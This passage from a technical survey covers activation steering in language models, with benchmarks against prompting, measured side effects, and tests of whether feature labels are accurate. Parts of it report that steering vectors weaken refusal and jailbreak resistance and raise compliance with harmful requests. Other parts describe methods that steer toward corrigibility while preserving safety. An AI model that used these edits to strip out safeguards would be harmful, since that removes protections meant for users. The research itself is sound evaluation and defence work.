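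Steering matches fine-tuning more easily than it matches prompting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) compared LoRA with a "shift adapter", a trained edit that shifts the model's activations, on all 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B. The two scored about the same. The tuning was unusually careful, since the researchers chose the training setting for each concept using only the other 499.

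### Tests outside AxBench

A weakness of AxBench is that each method ends up at a different balance between concept and quality. *Steer Like the LLM* removes this difference in a test of three character traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers adjusted the strength of each method until its replies were as coherent as prompted ones, and then compared how strongly the replies showed the trait, on a scale of 0 to 100:

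| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The methods rank in the same order as on AxBench, though the models and the kind of behaviour are different. PSR's lead is negligible on the two Llama models and clear on Qwen. This may be because Qwen tends not to follow prompts to behave badly, and editing its activations can bypass that tendency. If so, PSR's advantage might not extend to harmless traits.

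The same paper includes a test scored by a program instead of an LLM judge. The model must produce a certain format, such as a reply with a given number of sections. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting was correct 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. On three smaller models, the two were within four percentage points of each other. Part of the gap comes from the task itself, because a vector that means "use several sections" can't also specify whether the user wants two or three, while a prompt can do so in one word.

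Combining prompting with steering worked best. Adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma 2 9B, with almost no change in coherence. On Mistral 7B the gain was larger, from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. For a developer who already has a working prompt, this result is more useful than a comparison of the two methods, because it shows that steering can improve on the prompt alone.

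### Larger and newer models

The evidence on larger models is limited. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, which found that RePS narrows prompting's lead, tested Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters on only 100 concepts. The concepts came from the SAE labels for Gemma 2 9B, so they had no special connection to the models being steered.

The largest model in these comparisons is Qwen 2.5 32B, which *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tested on 100 concepts. Prompting scored 1.060 on AxBench, the best vector that edited every token scored 0.982, and a vector that edited only four tokens of the prompt scored 1.102. With 100 concepts, the four-token vector's lead of 0.04 over prompting could be luck. The AxBench score also leaves out the effect on the model's other abilities. On a short set of school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 97% to 93% with the steering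 prompt and to 79% with the four-token vector.

Prompting scored no higher on the 32-billion-parameter model than on Gemma 2 9B, and the paper suggests that prompting has stopped improving with model size. This comparison can't settle the question, because the two models come from different families and the larger one was tested on fewer concepts. Between the two Gemma 2 models, prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to 1.075, which suggests that it does improve with size.

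Difference-in-means vectors have not done better on newer small models. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts each, at a range of steering strengths. Steering succeeded in 19% of cases on Qwen3 1.7B, 16% on Llama 3.2 3B and 22% on Gemma 2 2B. These rates appear to include strengths that were plainly too low or too high, so a vector with a tuned strength would do better. However, the strengths that worked varied widely across concepts and prompts.

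No one seems to have repeated the full comparison on a frontier model, probably because few researchers outside the companies that make those models can edit their activations.

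## Measuring unintended effects on other behaviour

AxBench rates only the replies its judge sees, so it can't detect whether a vector for apple trees has also made the model worse at maths or more willing to help with something dangerous. To measure specificity, researchers steer a model towards one behaviour and test it on others. They have found side effects in almost all of these tests. In the broadest comparison so far, steering with SAE features did at least as much damage, relative to the control it gave, as steering with averaged vectors.

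### Steering Claude's bias features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) studied steering in Claude 3 Sonnet more systematically than the public Golden Gate Claude demo had. The researchers steered the model with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, and ran the same tests each time. Two tests measured general knowledge, and the others measured stereotyping and opinions on abortion and immigration.

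General knowledge remained largely intact at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. Someone who tested only general knowledge would have concluded that steering within it was safe.

The tests of related behaviour were less reassuring. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, although the texts that activate the feature suggested no link with age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

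The labels also didn't reliably show whether steering with a feature would increase or decrease a behaviour. A label describes only the topic that activates the feature, so turning up "gender bias awareness" doesn't necessarily reduce gender bias, though a developer would probably expect it to.

Some features worked as the researchers hoped. For example, setting the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature to 5 lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, and the model answered the bias questions as accurately as before.

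The study's results were noisy because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. With 29 features and many bias scores, a few surprising effects would also appear by chance. The researchers steered the user's question as well as the reply, which may have added side effects. In a small comparison, prompting produced about the same mix of intended and unintended effects as steering features, so this early study provided no evidence that steering features was more precise.

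### Three kinds of specificity

The knowledge tests in that study correspond to the general check of Goyal and Daumé, and the bias tests come closer to their control check on related behaviour. Nothing in it resembled their robustness check, which repeats the control check on harder input, such as a jailbreak. For each check they compute the same difference,

$$\Delta = m(\text{steered model}) - m(\text{unsteered model}),$$

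where $m$ is a score such as accuracy on maths questions or the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely.

They tested five methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and took care to keep the models safe. The goal was to reduce mistaken refusals, but the training examples also included harmful requests followed by refusals. They chose the strength that best separated the two kinds of request, so that the model answered harmless requests and still refused harmful ones. One of the methods, partial orthogonalisation, goes further by projecting the direction for genuine refusal out of the vector for mistaken refusal. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

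| Method | Answers harmless requests that look risky | Knowledge (MMLU) | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84% | 55% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference in means | 92% | 48% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 55% | 87% | 25% |
| Supervised steering vector | 88% | 47% | 98% | 36% |
| ReFT-r1 | 89% | 58% | 94% | 32% |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 93% | 54% | 94% | 30% |

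On ordinary harmful requests, most steered versions of one model looked almost as safe as the original, but with a jailbreak, the share of safe replies fell by 19 to 30 percentage points. On the other three models, it fell by 5 to 18 points. Every method reduced resistance to jailbreaks on every model, and vectors that removed more mistaken refusals generally reduced it more.

The general check can also miss losses that a developer would care about. Goyal and Daumé found no statistically significant loss of knowledge on this model, but two of the methods scored seven or eight points lower on MMLU. A test with 500 questions can easily miss a loss of a few points.

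Goyal and Daumé plotted activations from the Qwen model to explain the lost resistance to jailbreaks. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model readier to answer harmless requests would affect both. The plot shows only two of several thousand dimensions, so this explanation is plausible rather than demonstrated. Including jailbreaks in the training examples might help, though Goyal and Daumé doubt it would help against new attacks.

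The same thing happened when models were steered toward a very different goal, trusting a supplied document when it contradicted what they remembered. In the control check, which gave them no document, the steered models still answered correctly from memory. But irrelevant text misled them more often than before steering.

Goyal and Daumé left out SAE features because earlier work had found that features steer worse and that SAEs often lack a clean feature for refusal. Their results therefore don't show whether steering with a feature would reduce the model's resistance less than steering with an averaged vector.

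### Measuring every behaviour against every other

A control check can only detect side effects that researchers thought to test for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and harmful-intent detection, and measured how steering each one changes all the others. They call the result a cross-effect matrix.

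They built a separate matrix for Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and discarded vectors that failed to change their target behaviour, which left 47 to 52 per model. They then found the range of steering strengths over which the text stayed readable. At five strengths within that range, the model wrote four replies to each of 96 prompts, and an LLM judge scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

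For vector $i$, behaviour $j$ and prompt $p$, they fitted a line to the scores as the strength increased. If $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of that line, the entry in the matrix is the average slope over the $P = 96$ prompts:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \hat\beta_{ijp}.$$

The total change in score is the slope multiplied by the width of the range. If formality has a slope of 0.1 on concision and a usable range from −2 to 2, steering across the whole range raises the concision score by 0.4.

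Between a third and a half of all pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest on Gemma 3 4B were over a full point. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007, so the effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. The number of side effects varied widely with the behaviour being steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for harmful-intent detection changed nine.

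Some of the side effects in this count are not harmful. A single pattern, in which steering makes the model elaborate more or less, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. A developer who asks for thoroughness would probably expect deeper explanations, but the matrix counts them as a side effect. However, about half of the significant effects barely changed when the researchers removed this pattern, and differences in reply length explained at most 19% of them.

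The scores are only as reliable as the LLM judge that assigns them. A second LLM agreed closely with the judge (rank correlation 0.93), but human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours. Agreement between the two LLMs doesn't establish that the scores are correct, because both could misunderstand a term such as "initiative" in the same way.

### Why the angle between two vectors is a poor guide

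Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two steering vectors doesn't reliably predict side effects, although many researchers use it for this purpose. By this measure, a vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal vector, for instance, should not affect refusal. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal vector had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

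Side effects are often asymmetric, which is part of the reason the cosine similarity between two steering vectors doesn't reliably predict them. On Gemma 3 4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so for these pairs it must predict the wrong sign for one of the effects.

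The worked example produces such a pair if later layers read formality with (1, −1) and business with (0.6, 0.8). Adding one unit of the formality direction, (1, 0), raises the business reading by 0.6. Adding one unit of the business direction, (0.6, 0.8), changes the formality reading by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The cosine similarity of the two steering directions is 0.6 in both cases. The asymmetry comes from the difference between writing and reading directions that Garg and colleagues described.

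### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues turned this into a forecast that needs no steered text. From one to two thousand ordinary replies, they trained a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour at a later layer, and a linear map $W$ that predicts the later layer's activation from the activation at the steering layer. The forecast for steering with vector $v_i$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

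$Wv_i$ estimates what remains of the vector when it reaches the later layer, and the dot product estimates how much the probe will respond. This forecast needs far less computation than measuring the full matrix, which takes about 128,000 steered replies per model.

It predicts the direction of an effect correctly more often than not. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it was right about whether the effect was an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50 to 58%.

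It is much worse at ranking the side effects. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise doesn't explain the shortfall, because agreement between two halves of the measured data was 0.79 or higher. The rankings cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour is affected. Some behaviours are easily disturbed whatever the developer steers, and a developer can find the largest side effects better with a list of those behaviours than with the forecast. Developers could sensibly test the behaviours on that list first and use the forecast to predict which way each is likely to move. Ong and colleagues tested only difference-in-means vectors. The forecast could also take an SAE feature's direction as input, but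 nobody has yet tested it on one.

### SteerScope's curves of efficacy against side effects

A method can have few side effects because it does very little. SteerScope, the test suite from Yang and colleagues, therefore runs each adjustable method at a range of strengths, typically fourteen, and plots side effects against efficacy. This gives a curve for each method instead of a single score.

The suite compares 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. It has 15 metrics. One measures efficacy, using AxBench's concept rating from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

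- fluency and relevance to the instruction
- language understanding, knowledge, maths, and following instructions about format
- unsafe replies to harmful requests, and mistaken refusals of harmless ones
- truthfulness, and two scores for social bias

The last three metrics measure how well a method works in other languages, how many training examples it needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

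To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues measure how much each metric worsens and divide by the length of its scale. If $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on metric $j$ at strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is the length of the scale, then for metrics where higher is better

$$d_j(\alpha) = \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}, \qquad D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j(\alpha).$$

For metrics where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. A composite $D$ of 0.10 means the eleven metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their scales.

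No activation method achieved higher efficacy than the prompt without also having a larger composite side effect. The strongest alternative to the prompt was PSR applied at every layer. At its best strength, it raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. PSR is the method that beats prompting on AxBench, but AxBench mostly leaves out these side effects.

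PSR had more side effects than prompting, but it also expressed the concept more strongly. A prompt gives one point on the graph, and a developer who needs more of the concept than the prompt delivers may accept the extra side effects. The curves show only that, on these two models, PSR can't give more control than a prompt with fewer side effects.

The result mostly holds when the metrics are weighted unequally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. When the weights were spread over many metrics, the prompt remained unbeaten in at least 99.8% of draws. When a few metrics carried nearly all the weight, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that does better than the prompt on both efficacy and those side effects.

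An average over eleven metrics can also hide a serious problem. If a vector lowers maths accuracy from 60% to 38% and changes nothing else, the composite is only 0.02. The safety score may also be too high for a badly damaged model, because a nonsensical reply is unlikely to count as unsafe. The methods' rankings differed from metric to metric, and mistaken refusals had little or negative correlation with most of the other metrics.

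Weak steering sometimes improved a model's scores. Soo and colleagues had seen a similar small rise and suggested that some vectors act as helpful noise. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors on the 2B model, the gains in knowledge scores disappeared or became losses. Noise would have helped equally in both directions, so the improvement seems to come from a connection between the steered concept and the test.

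### Where sparse autoencoder features fall

SteerScope includes both kinds of SAE feature that Wu and colleagues had tried: the feature whose label supplied the concept, and the feature that best detects the concept. The table compares them with other methods on 50 concepts, using each method at the strength that gave it the best overall score. "Quality lost" is the fall in the relevance rating plus the fall in the fluency rating.

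| Method | 2B: concept gained | 2B: quality lost | 9B: concept gained | 9B: quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.55 | 1.41 | 0.30 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

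The features were no more precise than the difference-in-means vector, measured by the points of quality lost for each point of concept gained. On the 2B model, the feature chosen by label lost 1.8 points, the feature chosen by detection lost 3.4, and the difference-in-means vector lost 1.7. On the 9B model, the figures were 2.7, 2.1 and 1.1. Prompting lost about 0.1.

These ratios are rough, because side effects don't grow in proportion to strength and the methods reached different levels of efficacy. They also cover only two of the eleven side effects. Still, on the 9B model, the feature chosen by label produced less than half as much of the concept as the averaged vector did, and it reduced quality slightly more.

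The comparison doesn't include features selected by output score, which steer considerably better and might also do less damage to other behaviour for the same steering effect. SteerScope's results are evidence against picking a feature by its label or by how well it detects the concept, the two things a developer can most easily look up.

A labelled feature has the advantage of needing no examples. When Yang and colleagues gave each of the other methods only 24 examples per concept, the feature and the averaged vector both barely improved the overall score on the 2B model, by about 0.03. On the 9B model, the averaged vector still improved the score by much more than the feature did (0.21 against 0.07), and prompting, which also needs no examples, improved it by 1.06.

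Testing only in English would have understated the damage from steering. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering usually produced the concept about as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency suffered more. On the 2B model, the loss in quality rose from 0.53 to 1.18 for the difference-in-means vector and from 0.28 to 0.59 for the feature chosen by label. Prompting kept all of its overall improvement in the new languages, while the difference-in-means vector kept 46%. The gap was much smaller on the 9B model, where prompting kept 95% and the vector kept 88%.

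### Side effects on safety, and tests at a fixed strength

Two earlier benchmarks measure parts of the same problem. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to stop refusing, to hallucinate less or to be less biased, and tracked changes across 18 datasets that also covered reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and political views. They summarise the side effects with

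$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If one of ten scores falls by 30 points and the rest stay the same, the result is 9.5, where an ordinary average would be 3. It also means that improvements count as side effects.

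All five methods in the benchmark had substantial side effects, even though the researchers had rejected any setting that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Reducing hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right on one model and up to 28% to the left on another. Removing refusals worsened judgements about everyday morality by up to 26%. These are the extreme cases, but a developer trying to reduce hallucination probably wouldn't test for political views. The benchmark includes no SAE methods.

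*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each steering method at one strength, chosen in advance, with three checks: whether it controls the behaviour, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether the control survives changes to the prompt. Some methods fail the first check. On a hallucination test with Llama 2 7B, a difference-in-means vector raised the score from 58% to 84%, while a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation in the activations, lowered it to 28%. The difference-in-means vector lost some of its effect when the prompt included a role instruction.

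A fixed strength is realistic, since nobody retunes a vector for every user. But Ding and colleagues choose the strength that gives the most control, without considering its side effects. A method that fails the second gate might have passed it at a slightly lower strength.

### Cleaning the vector

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, tried to repair steering vectors that weaken refusal by projecting the refusal direction out of them. This didn't fully restore safety on a Qwen model, and it reduced the intended effect on a Llama model. These results fit Ong and colleagues' finding that a vector's angle to the refusal vector is a poor predictor of its effect on refusal.

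OPIUM, their alternative, looks for a new vector $v$ by its effects at a later layer. Let $z^{v}(x)$ be the activation at that layer for the last token of prompt $x$ when the model runs with $v$ added, and let $v_A$ be the original vector. Gradient descent reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \big\lVert z^{v}(x_A) - z^{v_A}(x_A)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big\lVert z^{v}(x_B) - z^{0}(x_B)\big\rVert^2,$$

averaged over benign prompts $x_A$ and harmful prompts $x_B$. The first term keeps the model close to its steered state on benign prompts, and the second keeps it close to its unsteered state on harmful ones. After each step, OPIUM rescales $v$ to the length of $v_A$. The search needs only 32 prompts of each kind and takes minutes.

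One vector may not be able to do both jobs, because the model receives the same vector on every prompt. Suppose the layers in between were linear, so that adding $v$ always shifted the later activation by $Wv$. The best compromise would then have $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the original vector's effect on both kinds of prompt, which amounts to weaker steering. Fixing the vector's length wouldn't prevent this, because the search could make up the rest of the length with directions that have no effect on later layers, like the postal-address dimension in the worked example. OPIUM can improve on a weaker vector only if the same vector has different effects on later layers for harmful and benign prompts.

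Real models are not linear, and the results suggest that this sometimes helps a lot. Aravindan and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The original vector raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. With OPIUM, the rate was between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on which later layer the researchers used for the comparison. They have no principled way to choose that layer.

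They also applied the method to a refusal vector, with the roles of the two kinds of prompt reversed:

| Model | Vector | Fully answers harmless requests | Complies with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| | Refusal | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| | Refusal with OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| | Refusal | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| | Refusal with OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

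With the new vector, Qwen answers more harmless requests and complies with fewer harmful ones than it does unsteered, which a weaker refusal vector couldn't achieve. But the new vector keeps only about a quarter of the original's safety gain. On Llama, OPIUM recovers 43% of the lost answers to harmless requests and gives up half of the safety gain. The original vector at about half strength might have done the same.

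OPIUM also depends on the unsteered model behaving in a way worth copying. Aravindan and colleagues mention a vector that makes a model write in another language. Its refusals of harmful requests should then be in that language too, but the unsteered model refuses in English, so OPIUM would pull the vector back towards English.

### Retraining the layer that receives the vector

Supervised transcoder replacement (STR), from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, changes the model instead of the vector. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce a feedforward layer's output instead of its own input. Yu and colleagues replace one feedforward layer with a transcoder and train it together with a temporary steering vector. The training has three goals:

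- With steering on, the model should show the target behaviour.
- With steering on, its replies to harmful requests should stay close to those of the original model.
- With steering off, all its replies should stay close to those of the original model.

They then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector, and compute a new steering vector in the transcoder's feature space by any method. The new vector can change only 256 features, out of 65,536 in the Gemma models and 131,072 in Llama. Because the protection is already in the layer, the method that finds the vector doesn't need its own safety objective.

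The table shows the average probability of the answer that accepts correction, and the share of harmful requests the model complied with. The harmful requests came from three datasets that Yu and colleagues kept out of training.

| | Gemma 3 4B: accepts correction | Gemma 3 4B: complies | Llama 3.1 8B: accepts correction | Llama 3.1 8B: complies | Gemma 3 12B: accepts correction | Gemma 3 12B: complies |
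|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 17.2% | 73.2% | 10.9% |
| Difference in means | 80.3% | 45.9% | 83.2% | 25.8% | 81.5% | 32.8% |
| OPIUM | 80.7% | 38.9% | 80.8% | 17.4% | 81.4% | 26.3% |
| STR, steering off | 78.5% | 10.9% | 79.3% | 16.3% | 78.2% | 11.1% |
| STR, difference in means | 79.5% | 14.5% | 82.2% | 14.4% | 84.1% | 12.3% |

STR removes nearly all of the increase in harmful compliance on both Gemma models, while OPIUM removes only a fifth to a third. On Llama, OPIUM does almost as well as STR but loses more than a third of the intended effect. STR also fixed a supervised steering vector on Llama that had made the model less likely to accept correction than without steering.

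The row with steering off already shows about half of STR's gain in accepting correction, so the training has changed the model itself, and setting the strength to zero no longer restores the original. STR is in part a way of fine-tuning one layer. Yu and colleagues did not compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples or with a prompt, and either might be a simpler way to gain a few more points of corrigibility safely.

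The experiments also used the same strength for every method. On Gemma 3 4B, the averaged vector raised corrigibility by three points but quadrupled harmful compliance. Nobody would deploy it at that setting, and a lower strength would have made it a stronger baseline for STR.

Both remedies protect only what the developer includes in the training examples. The main experiments measured compliance with harmful requests, and OPIUM's also measured mistaken refusals. They didn't measure maths, truthfulness or most of the behaviours in Ong and colleagues' matrix. They also didn't use jailbreaks, so a vector or layer that passed these tests could still fail Goyal and Daumé's third check.

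## Testing whether a steering vector means what its label says

A vector labelled "formality" can make replies more formal and still have the wrong label. This was true of the difference-in-means vector in the worked example, half of which was about business. The label matters because developers use it to predict what the edit will do on untested prompts. Tests of efficacy and side effects don't show whether those predictions are right, since they cover only the prompts and behaviours someone chose to measure. Several studies from 2026 tested labels directly and found some that held only for certain inputs or strengths.

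### The coffee feature that responds to coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs, and reproduced the basic results. One feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for regret, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved as their labels suggested.

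A feature in layer 29 had almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model could still write about a burial but used words like "casket" instead. Another feature, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded to the word "exposure" in any sense. Turning it down also suppressed the word in a text about photography.

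Steering exposed these errors only because the researchers chose prompts for which two interpretations of the feature imply different results. If they had turned the layer-29 feature down on a prompt about breakfast, the model would probably have mentioned coffee less, and the wrong label would have seemed correct. An LLM had written the labels from texts that activate each feature, and the texts for this one presumably mention coffee far more often than coffins.

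Ronge and colleagues hand-picked a small number of features and tested each on a few sentences, so their study doesn't show how common such errors are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use features for safety.

### Steering grids

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) compares this to reading one cell of a table. The paper's grid varies the strength along one axis and, along the other, whether the researchers steer with the feature alone, with several features together, or with a random direction.

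One of their features, in Qwen3 1.7B, is active when the model says things like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". Turning it up ought to produce more disclaimers. They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted the replies that contained one:

| Length of the added vector | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
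| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

The model's own activations have an average length of about 840 while it writes a reply. At a steering strength of 500, the model dropped the disclaimer and wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". The label describes when the feature is active, but using it to predict the effect of turning the feature up would have given the wrong direction.

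Damaged text explains part of that effect. Only 12 of the 96 replies at 500 had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The standard check, which looks for very short replies and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, found nothing wrong with any of the replies at 500. A second feature also produced less of its topic at high strength, but 89% of those replies were word loops or nonsense.

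The result on Gemma 2 2B is cleaner. When the researchers turned down a similar disclaimer feature, the share of replies using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the text stayed about as varied as normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call this a switch from one form of output to another. But disclaimers fell only from 97% to 61%, so most replies contained both forms. Based on the feature's label, we would expect fewer disclaimers but not more use of "we", which looks more like an ordinary side effect than a switch.

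Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch. Steering usually damaged the text before it was strong enough to change the model's style, so they could easily have missed other switches.

Turning down several features at once can have effects that their labels don't suggest. The researchers took three Qwen features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, and turned each down by 500. None of them affected the model's recipe for tomato soup when turned down alone. When all three were turned down together, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content.

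The three vectors together have a length of about 955, so the damage might have come from the size of the edit. To test this, the researchers compared it with edits that distort the activation by the same amount:

| Edit | Replies with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| All three features, each at −500 | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy feature alone, at −1000 | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions, at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 |

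They also tried five other sets of three features at the same total length and got no placeholder codes in 360 replies, but all five sets caused more ordinary breakdowns than the original three. The placeholder codes therefore seem specific to the original three features, while damage in general is not. Random directions also did damage, reducing the variety of the text by about a third.

### One direction for four tasks

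The linear representation hypothesis usually comes with two further claims, which Hewitt quotes from Chris Olah of Anthropic: a longer vector represents more of the same concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt trained steering vectors that violate both claims.

The first experiment used gradient descent to find a single direction $v$ and four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ steers the model toward only the first task, adding $\alpha_2 v$ toward only the second, and so on. One task is writing with negative sentiment. A developer who found that strength first and then increased it to get more negativity would eventually get a different task.

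In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Adding them together steers it toward a third, unrelated task.

These results are less mysterious than they sound, because later layers are not linear. Suppose an added vector $(x_1, x_2)$ affects three tasks through three neurons:

$$r_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 2x_1), \qquad r_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

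The vector (1, 0) activates only the first neuron, and (0, 1) only the second. Their sum, (1, 1), activates only the third. The effect of a single direction can also change with its strength. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 1)$ is 1 at strength $\alpha = 1$ and 0 at $\alpha = 2$. A real model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so gradient descent can combine many such effects.

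Someone who believes in linear representations could reply that these vectors are unnatural. They were optimized by gradient descent, which could exploit any quirk of the network, including ones that never matter when the model runs normally. An averaged vector or an SAE feature at least comes from activations the model produces.

Hewitt disagrees, partly because trained vectors steer better. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

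The first part of this reply is weak because a vector can steer a model well without being anything the model uses when it isn't being steered. Better steering therefore doesn't make trained vectors natural. Asking for a definition is fairer, since people routinely attach concept labels to vectors without one.

The experiments refute the claims that a direction which steers for a concept must represent that concept at every strength, and that working vectors can always be added together. They don't refute the weak version of the hypothesis, as Hewitt says, since some directions may still behave linearly. They also don't show how often an averaged vector or an SAE feature behaves like the counterexamples, because Hewitt set out to construct these without measuring how common they are. The screen of 50 Qwen features gives some evidence on frequency. It suggests that clean switches are uncommon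 among features, though it was not a sensitive test. The warning applies directly to trained vectors, and their labels should include the strengths at which someone has checked them.

### Steering and the model's own activations

Different vectors can also have the same effect. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's output logits for a small change in the activation. If $J v_\perp = 0$, then

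$$J(v + v_\perp) = Jv,$$

so adding $v_\perp$ to a steering vector changes nothing that anyone can observe, at least for small edits. The postal-address dimension in the worked example was a case of this. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits on two families of models, and found that vectors altered in perpendicular directions steered indistinguishably from the originals. Successful steering therefore can't single out one vector as the model's own representation of a trait.

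Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared edits with the activations that a model produces by itself. They began with an edit that clearly has the meaning they gave it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activation and left the written text alone. The model then applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, as it should if the edit had changed the state. With random edits of the same kind, this happened about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state and not just a particular answer.

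They then ran a similar test on ordinary steering, using prompts that contain ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. They also made a version of each prompt with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The steering vector was a function vector, an average of the outputs of selected attention heads on the correct prompts. Adding it to a shuffled prompt should make the model do the task again.

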